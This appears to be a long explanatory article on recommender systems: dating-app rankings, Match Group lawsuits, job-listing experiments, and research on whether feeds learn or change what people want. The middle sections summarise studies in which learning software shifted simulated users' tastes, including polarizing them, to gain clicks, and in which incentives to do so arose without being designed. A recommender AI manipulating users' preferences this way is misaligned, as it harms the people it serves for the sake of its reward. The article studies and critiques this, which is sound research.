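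Experiments that change the ranking provide better evidence. Chen, Hsieh and Lin (2023), in *Reducing Recommendation Inequality via Two-Sided Matching*, tested a system that spread recommendations more evenly on a dating platform in Taiwan. In a large randomised experiment, it produced substantially more matched couples than competing systems. If those systems had only reflected whom people would choose anyway, replacing them should have made little difference.

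CoupLink's test of the ranking with a limit gave less clear results. For two weeks in January 2026, the app used the new ranking in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, and kept the old one in Kansai and Tokai. Sekiya and colleagues compared the change in Kanto with the change in the other two regions. Women in Kanto received more likes, but the number of matches did not detectably change, and people sent slightly fewer messages, if anything.

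Sekiya and colleagues attribute this to the top 0.1% of women, who had received 4.6% of all recommendations in Kanto before the test. These women liked men back unusually often, which raised their scores, but their matches were only about a third as likely as other women's to lead to an exchange of messages. When the researchers left them out, effective dates rose slightly and the fall in messages disappeared. But excluding them favors the new ranking, which was designed to take attention away from them. The test also had only one treated area and one comparison area, so something else that happened in Kanto during those two weeks could have caused the differences.

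Limiting how often a dating app shows popular users may not help the least popular ones. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) discusses a rule under which an app shows user A to user B only if it also shows B to A. If everyone sees ten profiles, nobody can be shown to more than ten people. But the app might still find no suitable partners for the least popular users, and show them nobody.

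What an app tells people about each other also affects whom they match with. In *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets*, Yoo, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied a platform where users normally had to bear a cost to find out whether someone was interested in them. When the researchers gave some users this information for free, those users matched with people less like themselves. Some of the similarity between partners on the platform therefore came from the cost of finding out who was interested, which the company could change whenever it liked. This qualifies the findings of Hitsch and colleagues.

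*Your Preference or Mine?* (Shi and Zhang, 2019) randomly assigned users of another dating platform to recommendations based on their own preferences, the other person's preferences, or both. Users responded to information about the other person's preferences and were more willing to approach people who might like them. They may have had good reason to change their minds, because a message is more worthwhile when a reply is likely. An app that gives people this information honestly is persuading rather than manipulating them, even though its ranking changes whom they meet.

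### Do apps profit from keeping people single?

Critics say that dating apps have a reason to recommend bad partners, because couples who stay together stop paying. Suppose an app charges $20 a month, and subscribers stay for an average of four months with its best ranking, paying $80, and six months with a worse one, paying $120. If the app gained the same number of new subscribers either way, it would earn 50% more with the worse ranking.

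But the number of new subscribers may depend on the ranking. Couples who met through the app may recommend it to their friends, and if the best ranking therefore attracts more than 1.5 times as many new subscribers, the app will earn more in total by using it. Poor recommendations can also make people give up sooner. Sekiya and colleagues report that CoupLink considers the chance of getting at least one match one of its most important measures, because it affects whether users are satisfied and stay.

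In Celdir and colleagues' economic model, recommending popular users more often can raise both a platform's revenue and the number of matches, so the company's interests don't always conflict with its users' interests. But an app usually counts a match when two people like each other, and critics worry about what happens later. An app that produced many matches but few lasting couples could keep its users hopeful and paying. The model and CoupLink's measure are good reasons to doubt that companies want users to have no dates, but they are much weaker evidence about whether companies want users to find a partner.

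The argument from reputation is also weaker for dating apps than for restaurants. Someone who hasn't found a partner after six months can't easily tell whether the ranking, her own choices or bad luck is to blame. She can try another app, but Match Group owns Tinder, Hinge, OkCupid, Match.com and PlentyOfFish, so her money may go to the same company. But Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted", which suggests the company expects customers to care whether the app works.

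Showing people more candidates can also keep them busy without helping them. Temple University's *The Secret To Making Matches in Two-Sided Markets* (2021) reports Jaehwuen Jung's finding that letting users of a South Korean dating app view and choose from more people didn't reliably lead to more matches.

Dating apps have an incentive to keep people single, but they also have incentives to help them find partners, and the experiments on dating apps haven't measured which is stronger. The most damaging evidence would be an internal test in which one ranking produced fewer lasting couples and longer subscriptions, followed by the company's decision to adopt it.

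### The cases against Match Group

Most of the legal cases against Match Group that are sometimes cited as proof of this charge concern something else. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the company of five deceptive or unfair practices. The accusation closest to matching was that Match.com had used "fake" love-interest ads to attract customers, according to Consumer Protection Connection. The others included unclear terms and difficult cancellation. Mondaq quotes an internal presentation that described the cancellation process as "hard to find, tedious, and confusing" and as taking more than six clicks.

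Match Group agreed in August 2025 to pay $14 million to settle an FTC deception suit, without admitting liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Match Group to Pay $14 Million to Resolve FTC Deception Suit* (2025). A federal judge's order of 13 August requires the company to explain the terms of its "six-month guarantee", make cancellation simple, and stop retaliating against customers who dispute bills. *Owner of Match.com, OkCupid, Other Dating Sites Will Pay $14M* adds that it must submit compliance reports. These terms would stop Match Group from trapping people in subscriptions, but wouldn't prevent it from ranking potential matches badly so that people choose to stay subscribed.

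In its second case, the FTC filed a proposed settlement on 30 March 2026 over claims that OkCupid had shared users' personal information with a third party despite promising to protect it, as Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) reports.

Private plaintiffs have brought a wider range of complaints:

- **Prices.** Tinder agreed to pay $60.5 million to settle a case about charging older customers in California more for its paid versions. Levine (2026), in *Tinder $60.5M Age Discrimination Class Action Settlement*, reports that about 268,000 people were eligible, that the final approval hearing was set for 4 June 2026, and that the time to choose a payment method ended on 18 August.
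- **Safety.** Rape survivors sued in December 2025, arguing that Hinge and Tinder could have removed serial rapists but didn't, according to The Markup's *Dating App Rape Survivors File Lawsuit* (2025).
- **Bans.** A man who said he had been paying Hinge about $500 a month filed a complaint on 21 November 2026, alleging that it had banned him without explanation. EconoTimes' *Hinge Faces Proposed $1.7 Billion Suit Over Alleged Unexplained Male-User Bans* reports that he is seeking class-action status, which would let him sue on behalf of other users too.
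- **Game-like design.** A proposed class action filed in California in February 2024 accused Match Group of making its apps addictive, with features like those of a game, to keep people paying.
- **Access to the best matches.** Another proposed class action, in New York, says that Match.com uses the promise of people's "most compatible" matches to sell subscriptions, without first revealing that this feature costs extra. Law360's *Match.com Omits That Best Matches Cost Extra, Suit Says* describes the complaint.

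The last two claims come closest to the charge that apps profit from keeping people single, but neither depends on how well the ranking matches people. The claim about addictive design concerns the incentive to keep users on the app, but rewards and notifications can be addictive even if the ranking is excellent. The New York claim concerns a ranking's output, but the alleged wrong is that Match.com hid the price.

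### Job lists assigned at random

Job platforms face the same two-sided problem, because a job has to suit the applicant and the employer has to want to hire her. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of ranking vacancies with the French public employment service. They emailed 102,314 job seekers in March 2022, of whom 18,947 opened their lists and took part, and 150,000 in June 2023, of whom 30,973 did. Each participant saw ten vacancies chosen by a randomly assigned ranking.

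A preference ranking ordered vacancies by how well they matched what people had said they wanted, such as occupation, pay and distance from home. A hiring ranking used a neural network trained on past hires to predict which jobs people could get. On average, the top vacancy in the hiring ranking was 2,027th in the preference ranking, and the top vacancy in the preference ranking was 4,403rd in the hiring ranking.

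In the first experiment, people clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies from the preference ranking and applied for 0.45%. The most successful way of combining preference with the chance of getting the job was to keep the half of the candidate vacancies that people were most likely to get and rank them by preference. This raised clicks by 0.64 percentage points, or about 15%, and people rated its suggestions highest.

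The researchers then built a new ranking that also used people's stated preferences and predicted applications to predict hires. In the second experiment, people applied for about twice as many of the jobs it suggested as of those suggested by the preference ranking. A ranking based only on predicted applications did about as well.

More applications don't necessarily mean better recommendations. Suppose a woman has a 10% chance of getting a job worth 10 points to her and a 30% chance of getting one worth 4. Applying is worth 1 point on average for the first and 1.2 for the second. If the time and disappointment of each application take away 0.5 points, she'll apply for both, so her applications don't show that the second should come first. Bied and colleagues therefore argue that a ranking should be based on both her chance of getting the job and how much she would gain from it. By their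 estimate, the new ranking came close to the best possible one. Compared with the preference ranking, it also roughly tripled the chance that a recommendation led to a hire, but only to about 1 in 10,000.

The researchers assigned the rankings at random, so the lists must have caused the differences in applications. But every participant got recommendations, so the experiments can't show what people would have applied for if they had searched on their own. The experiments were also too small to provide much evidence about employment. The first led to only three hires, and in the second only one ranking showed even weak evidence of producing more hires than the preference ranking.

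Even so, dating research has nothing as informative. OkCupid randomised the percentage that people saw, but not whom it recommended, and didn't publish the size of its groups. CoupLink tested one new ranking in one area. Chen and colleagues ran a randomised comparison of rankings, but they counted matches on the platform. The French researchers could check employment records to see who was hired, whereas a dating app usually loses track of a couple once they exchange phone numbers. Researchers would have to ask people months later whether they were still together.

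Experiments that randomise individual users are also harder to interpret on a dating app. If a new ranking stops showing Clara to Adam, she has more time for Ben, so his results improve even if he is in the control group. Job seekers also compete with each other for vacancies, which Bied and colleagues left out of their model. CoupLink reduced the problem by changing a whole region at once, but it would have needed many regions to rule out local coincidences. An app with users in dozens of separate cities could randomly assign a ranking to each city, then ask users a year later whether they had found a partner and check whether they were still paying.

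## Do recommenders learn what people want or change it?

OkCupid led people to send more messages by showing them false match percentages, but this result doesn't establish whether telling people how much they will like something changes how much they like it. Researchers have tested that question with television programmes and songs by altering the recommendations people saw.

### False stars

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ran three laboratory experiments for *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* In two of them, people rated television programmes after seeing a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted for them. Their own ratings moved towards the number they had seen first, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The effect was linear, so raising the displayed rating by a full star moved people's ratings about twice as far as raising it by half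 a star.

The same four researchers later studied what people would pay for digital songs, in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* (2018). They assigned star recommendations to the songs at random, so the stars carried no information about the songs. Even so, each extra star, on a scale of one to five, raised people's offers by 10–15%, according to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School.

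These results are strong evidence about what people say and offer, but a rating isn't the same as enjoyment. A viewer who sees 4.5 stars may like the programme more, or she may like it no more but doubt her own judgement when she rates it. The television experiments also surveyed people straight away, so they can't show a preference shift, which is a change over time in what someone likes.

*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* points out that even a brief distortion can skew a recommender's later predictions, because they are based on people's ratings. Suppose a recommender predicts 4.5 stars for a viewer who would have given 3, and seeing the prediction raises her rating to 3.5. The software then records an error of 1 star instead of 1.5, and recommends more programmes of a kind she finds mediocre.

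### Why changing a user can pay

A recommender can also have an incentive to change what people like. Suppose a woman clicks on 50% of the gardening stories in a news app and 30% of the crime stories, but after seeing five crime stories she likes them more and clicks on 80% of the rest. Over ten recommendations, gardening brings an average of 5 clicks, while crime brings 5 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.5. Software that picks each story for its own chance of a click will show her gardening, but software rewarded for total clicks will show her crime if it makes at least nine recommendations.

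She may be delighted with her new interest in crime stories, or it may be bad for her. The incentive to change her tastes is the same either way, because the objective counts her clicks and gives no value, good or bad, to the change itself.

X's published formula scores each post on the next response to it, but other companies have experimented with software that also takes later responses into account. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) note in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and learns which ones lead to the most reward over time.

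Kasirzadeh and Evans analyse such software with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For each moment, the diagram includes the user's past clicks, the software's recommendation, the reward, and the user's real interests, which the software can't observe. They include the user's interests because two people can have identical records for different reasons. For example, Alice and Bob have both clicked on three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about national politics, though nothing in their records distinguishes them.

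The diagram shows two routes from a recommendation to a reward. On the direct route, the software recommends an article, the user clicks on it, the click enters the record, and the software receives a reward. On the longer route, the recommendation changes the user's interests, which makes her more likely to click on something the software recommends later. Software can gain from the longer route only if it adds up rewards over many steps instead of counting just the reward from its current recommendation, because the reward on that route arrives at least one step later.

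Kasirzadeh and Evans call using the longer route "user tampering". By their definition, software exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations couldn't change anyone's interests. The baseline is therefore the same software trained on people whose tastes it can't affect, and such people exist only in simulations.

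Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five readers with different politics to test whether software would learn to show people articles they were unlikely to click on in order to get more clicks later. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, made 30 recommendations to each reader, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The most left-wing reader began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Based on research in which opposing views made people more polarized, Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the simulation so that each article from the other side raised a reader's chance of clicking on articles from her own side, up to 75%.

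The software spent most of the first quarter learning what left-wing readers liked. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. Opposing articles didn't change the centrist, and the software just recommended what he already liked.

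This strategy brought little extra reward. A crude rule that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source did about as well, yet repeated training kept producing the polarizing strategy. So a standard method can learn to change people even when the gain from doing so is small. But Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into the simulation, so the result is not evidence that real readers respond this way.

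### An incentive nobody meant to create

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that software can learn to change its users even when it is built to look only one step ahead. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that software causes in its own data. A recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its users better, but also by driving some of them away and changing the others until they are easy to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to drive away or change users "hidden" if the software doesn't learn to act on it, even with ample training, and "revealed" if it does.

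Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game. In each round, the learner can take an extra half point, but it then loses a whole point in the next round. A learner that always takes the half point averages −0.5 a round, while one that never does averages 0. A short-sighted learner counts only the current round, so it should always take the half point. When the researchers trained such learners individually, the learners almost always took it.

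The result changed when the researchers trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with duplicates of the best-scoring fifth, an established way to tune machine-learning software. Large groups of copies often learned to give up the half point. A copy that happened to give it up in one round did better in the next, so it was more likely to survive. None of the copies looked ahead, but the selection process favoured those that behaved as if they did. This behaviour is harmless in the game, but a recommender that behaves the same way could give up some clicks today to make a user more profitable next month.

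Short-sighted Q-learning also learned to hold back without selection among competing copies, in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous move, so when it held back, it tended to have held back the round before as well, which raised its current score. The software attributed that higher score to the current move, as if holding back paid off immediately.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. Showing people a topic made them more interested in it, and people used the site less if the top article didn't interest them, so the audience and its interests were bound to change somewhat. When the researchers added selection among 20 copies of the recommender, it became accurate sooner, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The extra change appeared only among copies that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, which suggests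 that less accurate copies couldn't find ways to benefit from changing users.

They also tried moving the copies between separate simulated worlds, so a copy that sacrificed points in one world wouldn't be there to benefit. This largely solved the problem in the simple game but not on the news site.

A company that keeps whichever version of its feed performs best is selecting in the same way. If X's engineers chose the weights in its short-sighted formula by how long they kept people on the app over three months, they would favour any weights that changed users in ways that made them stay longer.

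### Predicting and penalizing a change

Another remedy is to judge every recommendation by the tastes the user had at the start, but Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that the feed would then fall behind anyone who changed for their own reasons. Carroll and colleagues describe training the software as though its recommendations had no effect on users. This training ignores any gain from changing users, but the recommendations will still change them in ways that nobody has checked.

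*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes checking whether a new recommender would shift people's preferences before a company releases it. A neural network estimates what each person likes now from records of what earlier recommenders showed her and what she chose. The method then predicts her choices by assuming that the more she values an item, the more likely she is to pick it. Training adjusts the network until these predictions match the choices people made. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the estimates depend on that assumption being roughly right.

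The researchers then simulate the new recommender. They give it a person's history, it produces a list, and the network predicts what she would choose. They add that choice to her history and repeat these steps to forecast how her tastes would change over time.

Carroll and colleagues then compare this forecast with the user's natural preference shift, meaning how her preferences would have changed without the recommender. Ideally, they would base this on someone who could see and take in everything available, with no feed choosing for her. Nobody can do that, so they use a simulated user who gets random recommendations. To measure the difference, they compare how much the items the original user chose under the new recommender are worth to her by her new tastes with how much they would be worth by her natural ones.

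Finally, they train the recommender to avoid large differences by changing its objective to a sum of three values:

score = value by current tastes + value by starting tastes + value by natural tastes

Suppose months of recommendations have given a man a taste for conspiracy videos. One such video is worth 8 points by his current tastes, 3 by his starting tastes and 2 by his natural ones. A cooking video is worth 5 by all three. A system that ranks by current tastes alone puts the conspiracy video first, 8 to 5. The new objective adds the three scores, so it puts the cooking video first, 15 to 13.

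Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true tastes they could look up. The table shows average totals over 1,000 simulated histories, with engagement in the first column of figures.

| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by starting tastes | Value by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
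| Looks one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement by moving nearly everyone towards the same tastes. The negative figures mean that, judged by their starting or natural tastes, people would on balance have disliked what they ended up choosing. The recommender that looked only one step ahead pushed people in the same direction, though less strongly. Short-sighted software can therefore change people even when it gains nothing by doing so.

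With the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead did much better by the other two standards but lost about 30% of its engagement. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, and it is less than 8% when measured against the ordinary one-step recommender. But a company already using a recommender that planned ahead would probably not consider losing 30% of its engagement slight.

Unlike the researchers, a company couldn't look up its users' true tastes. The penalty still worked when the researchers trained the recommender using only tastes estimated from choices. The three values summed to 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. But the sum without the penalty was estimated at 7.17, more than twice its true value. A company relying on these estimates would have picked the better recommender but badly underestimated how far the other one pushed people from their starting and natural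 tastes.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that manipulating users would increase engagement. Simulated users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage, and users drifted towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. Real people also change because of what they come to believe about the world, which the simulation leaves out. The simulation shows that the method can detect and reduce such shifts, but not how often real recommenders cause them.

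The random baseline is also hard to apply to real life. A random selection from a real video site would be mostly unwatchable, and it wouldn't show how someone would have changed if she had spent the time with friends or books. The penalty also applies to any departure from that baseline, including a love of jazz that a woman discovered through her feed and is glad to have. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution.

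A simulation that starts from real records still has to assume what people will choose next. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started with the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They then simulated these people's later choices, repeatedly retraining the recommender on the results. At the end of the simulation, people who followed recommendations more often sometimes had a wider variety of choices than those who followed them less often. But when the researchers tracked the same people over time, variety fell with every type of recommender they tried.

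How often simulated people followed recommendations mostly affected how varied their choices were initially and had less effect on how much that variety declined, so it is hard to attribute the whole decline to the recommendations. Some of it may come from the assumption that when people chose for themselves, 80% of their options were things that were already popular or that they had bought or played before.

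### Is it getting harder to change one's mind?

Researchers without access to a company's software have looked for signs of its influence in public ratings. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (Rakova and Chowdhury, 2019) proposes a measure called "barrier-to-exit". It is meant to capture how much effort people must make before a recommender registers that they have lost interest in something, such as thrillers.

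Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied the barrier-to-exit measure to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. For each period, he scored a reader's interest in a category by multiplying her rating of each book by how closely the book fitted the category, then adding up the results. He counted her tastes as having changed when her score went from unusually high to unusually low, meaning at least two standard deviations above or below her recent average. The barrier-to-exit is the sum of her scores in between. It is higher for a reader who goes on rating thrillers for years before her score falls than for one who drops them after a few more lukewarm ratings.

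Among about 50,000 readers whose tastes had changed by this definition, the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or roughly 43% over the two decades. Rystrøm adjusted for how many books each person rated, since people who rate more would otherwise seem to face a higher barrier. The increase fits the theory that companies make customers harder to change because predictable customers are more profitable.

Rystrøm says he has no "smoking gun". Amazon's software probably learns more from what people browse and buy than from their ratings. The readers he could study were unusually active, and there were few of them in the early years, which makes the long-term trend uncertain. The measure can also be calculated only for people whose tastes changed, so any readers Amazon had trapped completely in one category would be missing from the data.

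The more basic problem is that he had no baseline of readers who never saw a recommendation. The barrier might also have risen among them, for example because publishers brought out longer series. In an earlier study of the film site MovieLens, which Rystrøm describes, the films that users encountered became slightly less varied over time, but the decline was smaller among users who followed the site's recommendations than among those who didn't. Without the second group for comparison, the recommender would have appeared to cause the decline.

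*Understanding or Manipulation* (2022) tries to work out how much of a new recommender's gain in clicks comes from understanding people better and how much comes from exploiting their weaknesses better. The method first estimates users' initial preferences, then collects training data, trains the recommender and lets it interact with those users. It then calculates two measures of how far their choices depart from their initial preferences.

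Suppose two new recommenders both raise clicks from 10 to 14 per 100 items. With the first, 13 of the 14 clicks are on things users would have favoured at the start, so it has probably understood them better. With the second, only 8 are, and the other 6 are on things users wouldn't have favoured. In tests on artificial and real data, researchers found that a high click rate didn't necessarily mean a recommender understood users better. Sometimes it came from getting them to choose more things they hadn't initially favoured. The training data made a large difference, especially for more powerful recommenders.

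Not all clicks on items that users wouldn't have picked themselves are the result of manipulation, since a good librarian also gets people to read books they wouldn't have picked. The method can identify recommendations that deserve a closer look, but someone still has to find out whether users were glad of them or were misled by a headline.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

The best evidence from a working recommender comes from a campaign meant to reduce use of the app it runs on. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies one of China's largest short-video apps, with more than 400 million daily users. The average user received about 400 videos a day and spent 1.8 hours on the app. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the app ran a campaign in which 28 celebrities told viewers in short, friendly videos that it was late and they should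 go to sleep.

The company randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. If one of these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the software added a fixed amount to the ranking scores of the reminder videos. It stopped once a reminder had appeared in the user's feed, so each person got at most one boosted video. Everyone else formed the control group and had the usual ranking. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from each group and found that 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, versus 2.3% of the control group.

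People in the campaign group used the app *more* late at night. Some of the increase lasted after the boost had ended:

| Change compared with the control group | Campaign week | Later weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% through week 8 |
| Total use | +2.18% | About +0.8% to +1.0% in weeks 1–6, then no detectable difference |

These are averages for everyone in the campaign group, including the majority who never got a reminder. If the whole increase came from the roughly one person in six who got a reminder because of the boost, those people's night-time use rose by 93% in the campaign week. That is a surprisingly large response to one video of less than thirty seconds. But people were assigned to the groups at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the increase, and people who never opened the app at night showed no effect.

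Luo and colleagues think the campaign retrained the recommender, which had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. Because the software seldom showed them any, it collected little evidence that could correct the mistake. The reminders broke this feedback loop because people responded to the celebrities. The software learned from their response and changed the feed in ways that kept them watching.

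The celebrities might instead have changed the viewers directly. A reminder could have worked as an advertisement for celebrity videos, or made people feel more attached to the app. The increase lasted after the campaign, when the effects of persuasion might have faded, but this doesn't rule out direct persuasion because advertisements can have lasting effects.

Luo and colleagues therefore looked at what the software recommended. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9% larger share of the campaign group's recommendations than of the control group's, and anime a 2.5% larger share. The share for books fell by 2.4% and for cars by 1.8%. The categories that gained most tended to be ones that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in fans' feeds before the campaign. Viewers don't choose what the app recommends, so the software must have been responding to something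 new in their behaviour.

They then separated what the software offered from how people responded to it:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that people played

In almost every category, people played a larger share of the videos the app recommended, and the increase had no detectable connection with how closely a category was related to celebrities. If the reminders had advertised celebrity entertainment, the increase should have been larger for celebrity videos and related ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that the software had probably become better at choosing videos within each category.

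They admit that the campaign might also have made people like the whole app more, which would raise the share they played in every category. But they point out that viewing of live broadcasts, which the boosted feed didn't control, stayed the same. That is reasonable evidence, although someone could come to like short videos more without becoming more interested in live ones.

Other findings fit Luo and colleagues' explanation less well. If the software had learned that people liked celebrities, celebrity videos should have been among the biggest gainers. But their share of recommendations rose by only 0.6% in the eight weeks afterwards, far less than that of games. The software may instead have learned from the extra hours of late-night viewing, whatever caused them. Luo and colleagues also found that celebrity recommendations increased most among people who had previously seen a moderate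 number of them, as their theory predicts, but those estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance.

The experiment is strong evidence that the campaign increased use of the app, and good evidence that the feed changed afterwards. It is weaker evidence that the changed feed caused the lasting increase, because the company randomised the reminders but not the software's learning. A follow-up could show all users the reminders but stop the software from learning from the responses of a random half. If use stayed high only among the other half, the software's learning would be responsible for the lasting increase.

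If Luo and colleagues are right, the recommender picked out something people already enjoyed and showed them more of it at two in the morning, without changing what they wanted. The researchers didn't ask whether those people would rather have gone to sleep, which is a separate question about their wishes for themselves.

A further test could distinguish more directly between learning people's tastes and changing them. Some weeks after such a campaign, the app could briefly show both groups the same randomly chosen videos. If the campaign had changed only the recommender, the two groups would make similar choices. If the campaign group still preferred celebrities and games more than the control group did, their tastes would have changed too.

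## How can the platform's effect be separated from what was there before?

Suppose a marketplace sells 200 copper kettles a week. Some buyers already wanted one, some liked the seller's description, and some bought the kettle because the marketplace's software showed it to them. For many buyers all three are true, so nobody can sort the 200 sales by cause just by looking at them. Dating apps and feeds have the same problem. A woman may agree to a date because she wanted to meet someone, because she liked what the man wrote about himself, and because the app showed her his profile instead of another.

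### One kettle, three orders

Suppose the marketplace also tries two other orders, each on a random group of shoppers of the same size. One order is random, and the other ranks products by how well they fit what each shopper is looking for. The actual ranking is based on both fit and the marketplace's profit.

| Order of the list | Kettles sold per week | Platform effect of the actual ranking |
|---|---|---|
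| Random | 120 | 80 |
| By fit to the buyer | 170 | 30 |
| Actual | 200 | |

The comparison with random order measures how much the marketplace's ordering matters to this seller. It helps show how dependent sellers are on the marketplace, but it's a poor measure of harm, because 50 of the 80 extra sales would also occur if kettles were ranked only by how well they fit buyers. The comparison with the ranking by fit isolates the other 30 sales, which occur because the marketplace pursues something besides fit. Those 30 are more relevant to a suspicion of manipulation. But someone has to define fit, and software that estimates it from past purchases will count tastes that earlier rankings helped to form.

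Both baselines still include the platform. Even in random order, the marketplace supplies reviews, quick delivery and a few hundred competing kettles. Without it, this kettle might sell 40 a week because few shops would stock it, or 150 because the shops that did would stock few other kettles. Prices and sellers would also be different, and reordering a list cannot reproduce those changes.

The 120 sales in random order also have more than one cause. If a plainer description would have sold only 105 kettles in the same random lists, the seller's wording accounts for the other 15. The wording may account for more sales under a different ranking, because a ranking can show the kettle to the shoppers who respond most to the wording. The separate effects of wording and ranking therefore may not add up to their combined effect.

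### Netflix against three baselines

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, did a similar comparison for Netflix, using 35 days of viewing by about two million Americans. They built a model that scores each title's appeal to a viewer based on what she has watched before, and adds a bonus if Netflix recommends it. They then simulated other ways of choosing recommendations. The share of days on which people watched something fell by 16% with random recommendations, by 12% when everyone saw the most popular titles, and by 4% with the kind of software Netflix used ten years earlier.

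The model also separates three reasons why viewers who get a Netflix recommendation for a title are likelier to watch it than average viewers who don't. Suppose 1 in 1,000 average viewers would watch a certain drama without a recommendation, and 30 in 1,000 viewers who get one watch it. In Zielnicki and colleagues' proportions, about 15 of the 29 extra viewers (51.3%) come from selection, because Netflix chose people who were likelier to watch the drama anyway. About 2 (6.8%) come from exposure, the boost that a recommendation would give with any viewer. The other 12 (41.9%) come from targeting, because a recommendation has more effect on the people Netflix picks than on people in general.

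So about half of the apparent effect of recommendation is good prediction, and crediting the software with every view of a recommended title would greatly overstate its influence. But the model treats a viewer's history as evidence of her tastes, and years of recommendations shaped that history. Some of the selection it measures may be the effect of earlier recommendations.

Netflix employed five of the six researchers and paid the sixth as a contractor, but they checked the model against a real experiment. In it, Netflix recommended some categories more and others less to eight groups of about a million people each. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with what they watched. This result supports the model's account of modest changes to the recommendations, but it supports the 16% figure less strongly because no viewers were given a wholly random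 home page.

### When a crowd arrives from somewhere else

Outsiders can't rearrange a company's recommendations, but they can sometimes estimate the effect of those recommendations from events they didn't plan. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) used sudden jumps in traffic to estimate how many clicks on Amazon's recommendations would have happened anyway. Their example is a shopper who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. If she was going to look for a hat regardless, they call this a "convenience" click, because the recommendation only saved her a search.

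Suppose a novel's page normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 visitors click on a second novel that Amazon recommends beside it. Then the author appears on television. The page gets 600 visits and the second novel gets 27 clicks, but the number of people who reach the second novel by searching for it stays the same. The broadcast therefore probably didn't make people want the second novel, and the 500 extra visitors had no special interest in it. They made 15 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. If people who aren't looking for the second novel click on the recommendation at that rate, it caused at most 3 of the 12 clicks on a normal day, and the other 9 were convenience clicks.

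Sharma and colleagues applied this reasoning to the browsing records of 2.1 million people who had agreed to share them between September 2013 and May 2014. They found 4,774 shocks, or days on which a product got at least five times its usual traffic. They kept the roughly 90% of shocks in which direct visits to the recommended products stayed fairly steady. The extra visitors clicked on recommendations about 3% of the time, which implies that at least 75% of ordinary recommendation clicks would have happened anyway.

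Clicks on recommendations made up about 30% of visits to Amazon's product pages. If the recommendations caused a quarter of those visits, they produced roughly 8% of the total. Sharma and colleagues point out that this is close to the result of a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site, where recommendations raised page views by 5–9%.

Even if the method is right that most people would have looked at hats anyway, it can undercount cases in which Amazon steered them to a particular hat. An ordinary visitor to the gloves page may want a hat without having any particular one in mind. She is more likely to click on a recommended hat than someone who came because of a television programme, so the method treats much of her interest as demand that existed beforehand. Yet without the recommendation, she might have bought a different hat.

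Sharma and colleagues also couldn't see purchases. They studied only the "Customers who bought this also bought" list, which was the same for every visitor, and e-books were over-represented among the shocks. They considered the effect of removing one product's recommendations at a time. If Amazon removed all of them, people would probably search more, which is one reason they consider 25% an upper limit on the share that the recommender caused.

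A company can measure the same thing more directly with a holdback group, a random set of users from whom it withholds a recommendation. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) describes this method for music streaming. A fan who checks an artist's page every week will play the new album whether or not the app recommends it. If 30% of users play an album after a recommendation and 22% of the holdback group play it without one, the recommendation caused 8 of every 30 plays. According to the paper, companies rarely use such data to train their recommenders, although a recommendation to someone who would have listened anyway takes a place that could have gone to something else.

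### Accounts that only follow recommendations

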